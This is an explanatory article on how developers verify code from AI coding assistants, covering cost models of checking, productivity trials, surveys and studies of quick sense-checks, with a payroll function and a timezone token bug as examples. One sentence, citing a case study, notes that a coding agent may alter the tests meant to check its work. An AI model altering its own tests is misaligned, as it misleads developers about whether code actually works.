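# How developers check AI-generated code while programming with an assistant

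## Programming alongside an AI assistant

AI coding assistants are programs that write code on request. Each is built on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned the patterns of a very large body of text, much of it source code. Developers often use assistants in the same editor where they write code by hand, and they have to decide what to do with each piece of code an assistant offers.

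Suppose a developer at a payroll firm needs a function (a named piece of a program that does one job) to count the working days between two dates. She types the function's name and a one-line comment describing it. A second later, the assistant suggests twelve lines of code, shown in grey at the cursor. The code counts the days from the first date to the second, skipping Saturdays and Sundays. She can accept the lines with one key, edit them, or reject them by continuing to type.

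The twelve lines of code would do for many purposes, but they ignore public holidays, and one easily missed comparison operator, `<` or `<=`, determines whether they count the final day. The developer's comment mentioned neither holidays nor the final day. Only she knows, or can find out, what the payroll rules require, and she wants to move on to the next function, which will use this one.

### From pair programming to the "AI pair programmer"

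Programmers were checking code as it was being written long before language models wrote any. In pair programming, which came in with the Agile methods of the 1990s, two people share one computer and one task. The driver types while the navigator reads along, points out mistakes, suggests alternatives and keeps track of where the work is heading. They swap roles often because a partner who never drives may come to feel out of the loop, according to *All I Really Need to Know About Pair Programming*, a 2000 article by Laurie Williams and Robert Kessler. In a survey reported in the article, about 90% of pair programmers said the navigator's main job was continuous analysis, design and code review.

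Review of this kind is quick because the mistake is still on the screen, so nobody has to trace a later failure back to the faulty line. Cockburn and Williams, in *The Costs and Benefits of Pair Programming*, described a 1999 experiment in which advanced undergraduates at the University of Utah worked either alone or in pairs. After a first assignment in which the partners got used to each other, the pairs spent about 15% more working time in total than the solo students, and their programs had about 15% fewer defects, judging by the instructor's test cases. Student assignments are weak evidence about industry, however, and when Ma, Wu and Koedinger (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Is AI the better programming partner?*, they found mixed results on quality, productivity and cost.

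Pairs also spend roughly a third of their time mainly on communication. A driver who explains a line aloud needs to have a reason for it. Some of the researchers whom Ma and colleagues cite attribute the success of pairing more to this talk than to any division of labour between driver and navigator.

GitHub (2021) borrowed the idea of pair programming when it released a preview of Copilot, which suggests whole lines or functions as the developer types, under the slogan "your AI pair programmer". The comparison partly fits, since Copilot responds to the code at hand, is always available, and on one reading acts as the driver while the human navigates. Critics objected that it lacked the productive conversation that made human pairs work. Ma and colleagues add that the human repeatedly has to take over as driver, and is solely responsible for understanding the code statement by statement.

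Whatever one calls the arrangement, the developer usually moves from writing code to reviewing it. "We effortlessly write code, but we put a lot of effort into reviewing it," said one of the 20 practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, a Japanese news report on the results, respondents put the share of their work code that agents had written entirely at about 47% on average, the share they wrote themselves with AI help at 38%, and the share they wrote without any at 27%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer bands.)

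The move is common but not universal. Respondents to another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), rated writing original code about the same with AI as without it, and reported reviewing pull requests, the changes that colleagues submit for approval, somewhat less. The two sets of findings can both be right, because reading a suggestion in one's own editor differs from reviewing a pull request. Respondents to the 2026 survey also reported talking problems through with peers less when they worked with AI.

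### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Twelve lines of code take roughly one or two hundred rounds. In the payroll function, once the sequence contains a check that a date's `weekday()` is less than some number, nearly all the probability falls on 5, because Python numbers the days from Monday as 0 and many existing programs test for weekends this way.

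The probabilities come from training. GitHub explained at the launch of the first Copilot that the model behind it, OpenAI's Codex, was trained on data with a much larger concentration of public source code than its general-purpose predecessor, GPT-3. Companies now usually train their models further on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, for instance by running tests on the model's code.

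The result also depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives for the task. For a suggestion at the cursor, the assistant builds the prompt from the code before and after that point and, often, passages from other files in the project. For a longer request, it adds the developer's instructions and any files that look relevant. A rule about public holidays that sits in a staff handbook or a colleague's memory has no effect on the result unless somebody puts it into the prompt. Where the prompt leaves a gap, the model produces what is usual in similar code, which is often what the developer wanted. But the model works only from the prompt and the patterns of past programs, so nothing in the process checks the code against what the developer wanted. Because the software chooses among likely tokens partly by chance, the same prompt can produce a different function on a second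 try.

### What each form of assistant puts before the developer

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asks developers in its *Survey Questions* about four modes of AI use: predictive text, chat, a "collaborative" mode for broad, coordinated changes, and an agent mode in which the AI works in the background, possibly without direct oversight. The collaborative mode overlaps with the chat and agent modes, and three categories are enough for discussing how developers check code: predictive text, chat and agents.

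**Inline completion** is code that the assistant proposes at the cursor as the developer types, like the twelve lines above. The developer still directs the work. She has just written the surrounding code, knows what she was about to write, and has only a small suggestion to check. But these suggestions appear without her asking, dozens of times a day.

In a **chat**, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back code with an explanation. She has to judge the explanation as well as the code, and whether code written from her description fits the program she is adding it to.

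A **coding agent** edits files, runs commands and works through several steps by itself. It runs the same token-by-token procedure in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and a surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues until it writes that the task is finished. The developer receives the agent's own summary and a diff, which lists every line added or removed and may span many files.

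Developers also have to judge the actions an agent takes while it works. Agents often ask permission before they run a command or read a file, and these actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that many who reviewed code carefully did not give actions the same care. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not significant.

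Few programmers read the output of a compiler, the tool that translates their code into instructions for the machine. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) rejects the comparison of agents to compilers because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent infers what an incomplete request meant and may alter the tests that were supposed to check its work.

By late 2026, agents given a goal can plan the changes, edit the files, run the program and its tests, and try again when something fails, all with little help. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* concerns an operator without formal training in software engineering who used an agent as the main developer of a working healthcare platform that she could not have built alone. One interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, with more than 16 years in the industry, had not written a line of code in six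 months but had probably submitted over 100,000 lines.

Most users report that they still keep control of their agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, while 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The size of the increase deserves some caution because the April sample was small and the yearly survey reaches mainly people who already follow the site, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes.

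### The vocabulary of checking

A *specification* is a formal or informal statement of what a program must do. The developer's one-line comment is a specification, but it omits which holiday calendar to use and whether the last day counts.

A *type checker* reads code without running it and checks that each operation receives the kind of data it expects. It would report an error if another part of the payroll program passed the function text instead of a date. It does not detect the missing holidays, because the count is a whole number whether or not it includes them.

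A *test* runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the dates Monday to Friday of the same week, the test might expect 5. Whoever writes the test has to know that 5 is right, because the answer would be 4 if the final day were not counted.

In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the shared program. The practice dates back five decades to Michael Fagan's formal inspections, and today it mostly takes the form of the pull request. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of review faster than people can. It proposes keeping human reviewers for a few kinds of change, including those whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. That exception may be wider than the paper's title suggests, since it covers even an everyday function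 with an unstated rule about holidays.

In a *sense-check*, a developer reads the code quickly and judges whether it seems right, without running it or working through its logic. The payroll developer sees a loop, a test for weekends and a running total, recognises the usual parts of a day-counting function, and accepts the code.

Developers combine these methods, but reading is the most common. Among the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Only 38% reported relying on automated tests, and 21% on another developer. These figures are self-reported, so they reflect what developers believe they do, and "inspected" can mean anything from a glance to an hour of reading.

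### Checking now, checking later, not checking

The most important checks in this setting happen during the programming session, when the developer is working alone and still remembers what she wanted. She builds on whatever code she accepts, and so does the assistant, because accepted code goes back into its prompt. A colleague who reviews her pull request hours or days later has a fresh perspective but sees a finished change, usually without the prompt that produced it or the versions she rejected. By then, other code may depend on the change.

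Some people do not read the code at all. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this practice *vibe coding*. He described accepting every change, no longer reading the diffs, and pasting error messages back to the assistant without comment until they went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Vibe coders still check whether the program appears to work.

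The term has since spread to any programming by description, which blurs a useful distinction between developers who read every line of an agent's code and those who don't. The distinction is also blurred in practice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One, an undergraduate, described asking an agent to implement something, checking a few functions, and moving on without reading the code. Others said they noticed how little they were checking only when something went wrong.

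A developer who wants to check the payroll function has to consider how much effort checking takes, what a check establishes, and why the code was written as it was. The time, attention and knowledge that checking requires make up the code's verification burden. If she does not know the payroll rules, she cannot tell from reading the code, however carefully, whether it handles holidays correctly. Code that has passed every check so far is plausible but may still be incorrect, and a glance, a type checker and a test each miss different mistakes. A human driver who had typed `<` could tell her whether leaving out the last day was deliberate. The assistant will also give her a fluent explanation, but she has no easy way to find out whether it reports what led the model to choose `<`.

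## How much time and effort checking takes

How long it takes to check code depends on what the developer already knows as well as on the code. The payroll developer's assistant suggested its twelve lines in about a second. If she knows the payroll rules, she may need only a minute to notice that the code ignores public holidays. If she doesn't, she has to find the staff handbook or a colleague who remembers the rules, and checking can take half the morning.

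A developer may check less than she needs to. If she accepts a function after a three-second glance, she has skipped most of the checking it needed. This makes checking time hard to interpret. Researchers can record how long a developer looked at a suggestion, but a short look may mean either that the code was easy to judge or that she hardly judged it.

### What counts as checking

Checking takes only part of the time and effort of using an assistant. Before checking, the developer has to write a prompt and wait for the model. If she finds a fault, she has to repair the code, ask for another version or write the function herself. A colleague may also spend time reviewing the finished change days later.

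A faster model shortens the wait for code but doesn't make the code easier to judge, while a fuller prompt takes longer to write but may avoid a repair. Many productivity studies don't measure waiting, prompting, checking and repair separately. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of software built with agents, points out that studies of Copilot and similar tools reported faster work without measuring the effort of writing prompts or evaluating and integrating suggestions.

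Checking and repairing code are hard to separate in practice. A developer who corrects a comparison operator as she reads is doing both at once, and she then needs to check the corrected function again.

### A simple cost model

For a single task, the assistant saves the developer time when

P + V + (1 − p)R < W

P is the time she spends on the prompt, including any waiting time she can't use for something else. V is the time she spends checking, p is the chance that the output is usable, and R is the time a repair takes when it isn't. W is the time she would need to write the code herself, including the testing she would have done anyway.

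In an invented example, a developer would take 20 minutes to write a function by hand. With an assistant, she spends 2 minutes on the prompt, and the output is usable 70% of the time. Repairs take 15 minutes when needed, so the expected repair time is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 minutes. If checking takes 8 minutes, the total is 2 + 8 + 4.5 = 14.5 minutes, and the assistant saves her 5.5 minutes. If checking the same code takes 14 minutes, the total is 20.5 minutes, slightly longer than writing the function by hand. The break-even checking time is 13.5 minutes.

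A more reliable assistant saves less time than one might expect. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the expected repair time from 4.5 minutes to 1.5, so the developer can spend 3 more minutes checking before the assistant stops saving her time. Even an assistant that was always right would save her nothing if she needed 18 minutes to confirm that its code was correct. In this example, a tool that halved a 14-minute check without making it less thorough would save more time than a perfect model that left the check as long as before.

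The designers of an assistant can apply the same comparison before the developer sees a suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposes that Copilot should withhold an inline completion if the developer would probably need longer to verify and edit it than to write the code herself. She spends time reading even the suggestions she rejects. To apply the rule, the assistant has to estimate how long she will take to verify the suggestion, how likely she is to accept it, how long she will then spend editing it, and how long she would need to write the code without it. The paper describes verification and editing time as especially hard to estimate.

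### Faults that get past the check

So far the model assumes that a check finds every fault. Shorter checks are less likely to do so, but the formula still counts every minute cut from V as a minute saved. A hasty check also reduces repair time, because a developer doesn't repair faults she hasn't noticed. If the payroll developer checks nothing, the only time she spends during the session is 2 minutes on the prompt, and the assistant appears to have saved her 18 minutes.

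A fuller model has to charge for the faults she misses. Let m be the chance that the output contains a fault and that her check misses it, and let L be the time the fault costs later, when somebody has to trace it, fix it and undo its effects. The expected total is then

P + V + (1 − p − m)R + mL

The table below uses the earlier numbers. The two hours lost to each missed fault and the chances of missing one are again invented, only for illustration.

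| Length of check | Chance of a missed fault | Minutes during the session | Expected minutes later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | 7.0 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| 8 minutes | 2% | 14.2 | 2.4 | 16.6 |

Skipping the check takes the least time during the session and the 8-minute check takes the most, but the order reverses for total time. Code written by hand has faults too, so a fair comparison should add the time these faults take to W. If the developer missed a fault in 2% of her own functions, writing by hand would take 22.4 minutes rather than 20.

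How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on L, the time lost to a missed fault. With these numbers, the 8-minute check is better than the 2-minute check only if a missed fault takes up more than 90 minutes. If it takes up less than 25 minutes, skipping the check takes the least time overall. On this model, Karpathy's tolerance of unread code in throwaway weekend projects makes sense. More checking makes sense for a payroll system, where a wrong day count may mean correcting everybody's pay.

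A developer notices the time she spends checking as she spends it. Skipping a check may cause problems later for a colleague or a customer, or for the developer herself in three months, when she no longer connects them with the check she skipped.

### Timing checks at the cursor

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure checking, made when Copilot mainly completed code at the cursor. The researchers had 21 programmers at a large organisation each do one short task, mostly in Python, using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their own screen, which the researchers' software had split into segments wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the programmer acted on one. Participants labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, crafting a prompt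 or verifying a suggestion.

Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, or a little under three minutes out of about 12. This was more than any other activity, with writing new code second at about 14%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all activities that existed only because of Copilot, including prompting and waiting, took 51.5%.

The 22.4% covers only reading and thinking, because running and debugging code had a separate label. It also leaves out some of that reading and thinking. Participants could give each segment only one label, and typing took precedence, so if somebody studied a suggestion and then began to write, the whole segment counted as writing. On the other hand, 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and newcomers may well check more slowly than regular users. The share also varied widely between participants, with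 a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study can't show whether verifying took more time than Copilot saved. However, 17 of the 21 participants agreed that they had finished faster with it.

The more durable finding by Mozannar and colleagues is that programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion. An assistant's maker can most easily measure the time between a suggestion appearing and the programmer accepting it, but that leaves out this later checking. Some participants accepted a suggestion first because the editor would then display it in colour instead of grey. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and wanted to see all of it before judging any part.

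When participants accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds checking before acceptance and 15.21 seconds in total, including later checks. The median rose from about 2 seconds to 6.5, so a minority of long checks accounts for much of the increase in the average. When participants verified a suggestion before accepting it, the average rose from 3.96 seconds to 7.03 because they rechecked 19% of these suggestions after accepting them.

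When programmers put off checking a suggestion, they went straight back to it only 53% of the time. The chance that they would edit a postponed suggestion was also 53%, against 18% for one they had verified first. Some of the postponed checking thus seems to have become repair work. Postponing the check also inflates acceptance rates, because a suggestion accepted "for now" counts the same as one the programmer has examined and approved. The researchers recommend counting the suggestions still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

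### What the productivity trials measured

Larger studies have compared how long whole tasks take with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

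Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. The 9% is an imprecise measure of checking because it includes cleanup, which is repair, and leaves out running tests, trying the program by hand and looking through diffs in the version-control tool, which were labelled separately. The labellers also started with the shorter recordings, which may have skewed the percentages.

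A rough calculation suggests that reviewing and cleaning can't account for the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning take 9% of the longer time, or about 11 minutes. Removing them would still leave 108 minutes, 8 more than without AI. The calculation is rough because using AI also reduced the time that developers spent writing code and looking things up. But it fits the researchers' account, which lists several likely causes, including the models' poor performance in very large projects and their lack of the unwritten knowledge that these developers had built up over years.

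Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and they often read, tested or modified a change before rejecting it. One developer wasted at least an hour on an AI solution before reverting everything and doing the task by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code that they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. These developers had high standards and knew the code well, so they may have checked more carefully than most.

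The 19% figure was measured with early-2025 models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out AI having made no difference.

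The true speedup was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. So the trial missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

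Both trials compared total time with AI allowed and with AI forbidden. Neither varied how thoroughly developers checked, so the effect of checking can't be isolated. The early-2025 recordings show how long developers spent on AI output, but not how long they needed or how many faults they missed. The published results of the second trial don't break time down by activity. Developers could have become faster between the two trials because checking got easier, because they checked less, or because the models improved so much that checking hardly affected the total. The drop from 22% in the 2022 study to 9% in the early-2025 recordings is not clear evidence of progress, because the two studies defined checking differently and gave people very different work.

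Some participants in the second trial worked on an unrelated task while their agents ran, which made it hard for them to say how long either task had taken. These developers lose almost nothing by waiting, but checking still needs their attention, and a developer running three agents at once can read only one diff at a time. For this kind of work, V has to mean minutes of attention, because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much attention checking took.

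### From many small checks to a few long ones

When people write code themselves, they check it as they go. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, observed how using an assistant changed this pattern. Twenty students each did four short Python tasks, two with Copilot's chat and two without outside help. The researchers switched inline completion off because, in pilot sessions, it often suggested most of the solution before participants had time to think. They then divided the recordings into stages, including verification, which covered both debugging the code and confirming that it worked.

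With the assistant, participants verified code less often but for longer at a time than without it. One participant working without the assistant printed intermediate results and repeatedly tested small pieces to avoid debugging everything at once. The difference in verification was not statistically significant, so the pattern is plausible but needs a larger study. The only stage that changed significantly was idea generation, which was shorter and less frequent with the assistant.

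The interviews and recordings suggest why it might be real. Sixteen of the participants had the assistant write most of their code, and 11 of these spent the verification stage reading through the result by hand to check its quality and whether it followed their intended approach. The four who wrote their own code used the assistant at this stage for tasks such as suggesting test cases that might expose something they had overlooked. Someone who receives a whole function at once has to work out its approach before looking for mistakes, a step that people who write the code themselves can skip because they already know what each line is for.

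Even with the longer checks, participants spent less time in total on the tasks with the assistant (566 minutes, against 703 without it), and two raters judged more of the assisted solutions fully correct (32 of 40, against 18 of 40). The rules favoured the assistant because participants working without it could not search the web or open documentation, and some handed in incomplete programs because they couldn't remember the Python they needed. The tasks were also short. Professional developers can receive far larger changes from agents, and 69% of the agent users surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with them.

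### What developers report

Surveys cover many more developers than recordings do, but they depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit. Participants in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, so answers about time saved or spent deserve particular caution. Answers about habits may be somewhat more reliable.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers the same questions twice. The second time, 82% felt that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the six development tasks in the questionnaire for which the average answer did not show a reduction. One participant reported spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Another recalled checking facts much more cautiously six months earlier. Even if both accounts are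 accurate, they don't show whether the burden of checking had grown, because the first participant may have had more AI code to check and the second may have stopped checking some of it.

The most widely quoted figures come from companies that sell tools for reviewing code. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), for example, 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Few careful developers would fully trust code from anybody, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The second is more informative because it means that about half the respondents commit at least some AI code unchecked, though it doesn't show how often.

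In one survey of developers, 59% said they put moderate or substantial effort into checking AI code, as TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports. In the same survey, 38% agreed that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing colleagues' code, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* goes further than the survey, claiming that nearly half of developers don't check AI code at all, and that 38% say this is because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. The first group is developers who don't "always" check, which can include people who check most changes, and the 38% were comparing the effort of reviewing, not giving a reason for skipping it.

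Sonar uses the term "verification debt", coined by Amazon's Werner Vogels, for the checking that developers leave undone. Mozannar and colleagues had already used much the same metaphor for suggestions that programmers accepted first and meant to check later. The comparison fits the cost model quite well, because the developer saves time now but may have to spend more later. Unlike a borrower, though, she doesn't know how much time she will have to spend, and if the unchecked code is correct, she won't have to spend any.

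In LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged into the shared program (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). This result appears more reassuring. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

The LeadDev result is compatible with Sonar's 48% because the surveys asked different questions. Sonar asked whether individuals always check before they commit, while LeadDev asked whether most or all code gets a manual review before merging, which can include a colleague's reading of the pull request. A developer who only glances at code before accepting it and leaves the reading to her reviewer would count as a lapse in Sonar's survey but as normal practice in LeadDev's. The difference matters for her own work because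 she may already have built on the code by the time the reviewer reads it.

Of the LeadDev respondents, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by people. A reviewer who understood the intent of the payroll function would know that it counts working days, but could approve it without noticing that it doesn't account for holidays.

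## What "it seems right" can and cannot show

A sense-check like the payroll developer's takes a few seconds, so if it were reliable, the verification burden would be small. How reliable it is depends on what she compares the code with in that time.

### Comparing code with a mental picture

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each while talking through what they were doing. The programmers switched between two ways of working, which the researchers call *acceleration* and *exploration*. In acceleration, they already knew what to write next and used Copilot to get there faster. In exploration, they were unsure how to proceed and used it to look for an approach.

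In acceleration, programmers judged suggestions by what the researchers call pattern matching. They looked for the function names, variable names and control structures, such as loops and branches, that they expected. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion built on a loop because they strongly preferred recursion, in which a function calls itself. Another described having a picture in mind that included the literal shape of the text, the methods the code should call and their order. This participant trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to that picture, and dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

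Much of a programmer's picture of a piece of code comes from code they have seen before. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, an influential paper from the 1980s, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers know a stock of typical program fragments, called plans, and the conventions for combining them. The payroll developer recognises her day counter by one such plan, the loop with a running total, and then hardly reads the rest, including the comparison operator. Barke and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which programmers who briefly saw small pieces of code answered questions about control flow better than questions about data or logic.

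During exploration, participants checked more carefully. Some read suggestions line by line, looked up functions in the documentation or ran the code. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) draws a similar distinction between systematic processing (rigorously evaluating the output) and heuristic processing (relying on rules of thumb).

A quick check can turn into a careful one when something looks almost right. One participant accepted a call to a function named `handshake()`, then checked and found that it didn't exist, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`, apparently without losing concentration.

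Careful checking also relied on rules of thumb. One participant who didn't know a networking library looked through several of Copilot's suggestions, saw that they all called the same method, and became "pretty confident" that it was the right one. Agreement among suggestions from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent programmers, because a gap in the model's training or in the prompt affects every suggestion.

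### Longer looks

People who spend longer looking at code also look at the prompt behind it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 28 participants, mostly students, who had 20 minutes to check and repair each of three small Java projects. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make typical errors, and everybody received the same faulty code. Participants often looked back and forth between the code and its comments, which contained the prompts. The researchers think participants were looking for mismatches between the prompt and what the code did.

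Even with this much time, participants fixed only about half the faults. The researchers had told 14 of them that Copilot wrote the code, and this group fixed 58% of the faults on average, while the other 14 fixed 45%. The informed group also reported more effort. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model wrote the code. A developer knows where a suggestion came from when she accepts it, but three months later it may sit unmarked among functions she wrote herself, and she may read it less suspiciously.

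These two studies used early versions of Copilot, whose mistakes were often cruder than those of current models. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It analyses 527 written accounts from a summer 2025 survey of researchers who program, mostly at American universities. Each respondent described one task they had done with an AI tool and how they decided whether the output was acceptable.

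Running the code was the most common check, mentioned in 53% of the accounts the researchers could classify. Respondents mentioned inspecting the output in 23%, reading the code in 19%, and relying on intuition or knowledge of their field in 11%. One described "reading it and seeing if I would have written same", which is similar to the mental picture Barke and colleagues heard about. Automated tests appeared in only 3% of accounts and review by another person in 2%. The true figures are probably higher, since someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have done other checks. Few respondents used agents.

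Respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between this confidence and the kinds or number of checks people reported. It did correlate with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task unaided (0.30). Brief written accounts are a coarse measure of checking, so the study may have missed a link. Still, a developer who feels sure about a piece of code has reason to ask which check made her sure.

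Developers can sometimes check a result just by looking at it. Several respondents who had asked for changes to a chart took the finished chart as proof that the code had worked, and for a change of colour they were probably right. But a table that merges two datasets can look normal even when hundreds of rows are missing.

### What a quick reader notices

A sense-check works best when a fault changes the general appearance of the code. If the payroll function had no weekend test, the developer would probably notice, because she expects to see one. She would also notice a function name she had never seen before, but this catch is less useful than it seems. Willison (2025) points out in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that a call to an invented function causes an error as soon as the code runs, so the developer would soon have found the problem anyway.

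A quick read can be more useful for noticing a wrong approach. One task in the eye-tracking study was to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. Part of Copilot's solution was a series of `if` statements that produced the answers to the sample problems. Running the samples wouldn't expose this, because the code gets them all right, but several participants noticed something strange. One at first assumed that the fixed numbers had a special meaning.

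Boundary cases are much harder to see. Both `<` and `<=` are common in loops, and a developer who has not decided whether the final day counts has no reason to prefer either.

Assumptions in generated code can be just as easy to miss. A participant in the study by Barke and colleagues accepted code that opened a file in read-only mode, and the program failed when it later tried to write to the file. The participant never found the cause, spent a long time adding code to flush the file (force waiting data onto the disk), and did not complete the task.

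Other faults depend on code that isn't on the screen. Suppose another part of the payroll program sometimes passes the two dates in the wrong order. The loop then never runs, and the function returns zero. Each part might look fine to somebody who read only that part.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) offers some support for this division. Practitioners surveyed for the paper said most of the typical bugs in generated code were easy to diagnose and fix. The exceptions were missing corner cases and misinterpretations of the request, which can leave code looking complete.

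Occasionally the suggestion is better than what the developer had in mind. One of Barke's participants saw Copilot add a check that two chat users were distinct, and said they probably wouldn't have remembered to include it on a first attempt. A developer who rejects everything that differs from her expectations would miss such improvements.

### A token that outlives its expiry time

Suppose a web service gives each user a token at sign-in, a string that the browser sends with every later request to show who is asking. Each token should last one hour. A developer asks for a function that reports whether a token has expired, and the assistant writes:

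```python
def is_expired(token):
    return token.expires_at < datetime.now()
```

The function reads well. Its name describes what it does, the comparison is in the right direction, and `datetime.now()` is the usual way to get the current time in Python. A type checker also accepts it, because both sides of the comparison are `datetime` values.

But another part of the program saves `expires_at` in UTC, the international reference time, without recording the time zone. `datetime.now()` returns the server's local time, also without a time zone. Python can't detect the mismatch, so it compares the two values directly and raises no error.

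If a server's time zone is five hours behind UTC, its clock shows 12:00 when a token should expire at 17:00 UTC. Since 17:00 is not earlier than 12:00, the function returns `False`, meaning the token is still valid. It keeps returning `False` until the server's clock passes 17:00, which is 22:00 UTC. The one-hour token therefore lasts six hours, and anybody who steals it can use it for five hours longer than intended.

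The function works correctly on a server that runs on UTC. On a server five hours ahead of UTC, it would treat a new one-hour token as already expired, and somebody would soon investigate because users couldn't stay signed in. The fault is easiest to overlook on servers behind UTC, where every user can still sign in and nobody complains. Whether a test exposes it can depend on the clock of the machine that runs the test.

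The developer can find the bug by reading the line of code only if she already knows how the program stores expiry times and which time zone the server uses, because the line contains neither fact. A developer who has seen this bug before may think to check which time zone each value is in. The fix is to store `expires_at` with its time zone and compare it with `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`. If the program had stored the time zone from the start, Python would have raised an error when comparing the two values, and the developer would have found the problem on the first run.

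### Tidiness as evidence of care

The token function looks like the work of somebody who knows Python well. When a person has written the code, that impression is some evidence that the code is correct, because a programmer who pays attention to clear names and conventional phrasing may well pay attention to boundary cases too.

Research on human-written code gives this inference some support. *Exploring the Influence of Identifier Names on Code Quality* (Butler, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2010) reports that Java classes with flawed names tended to be rated low in quality by static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) examined about 8,300 bug fixes in ten Java projects, using a statistical language model to measure how improbable each line was. Lines with bugs tended to be more improbable,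 and became less so after the fix. Inspecting the most improbable lines was about as effective, for the effort involved, as using some well-known bug-finding tools.

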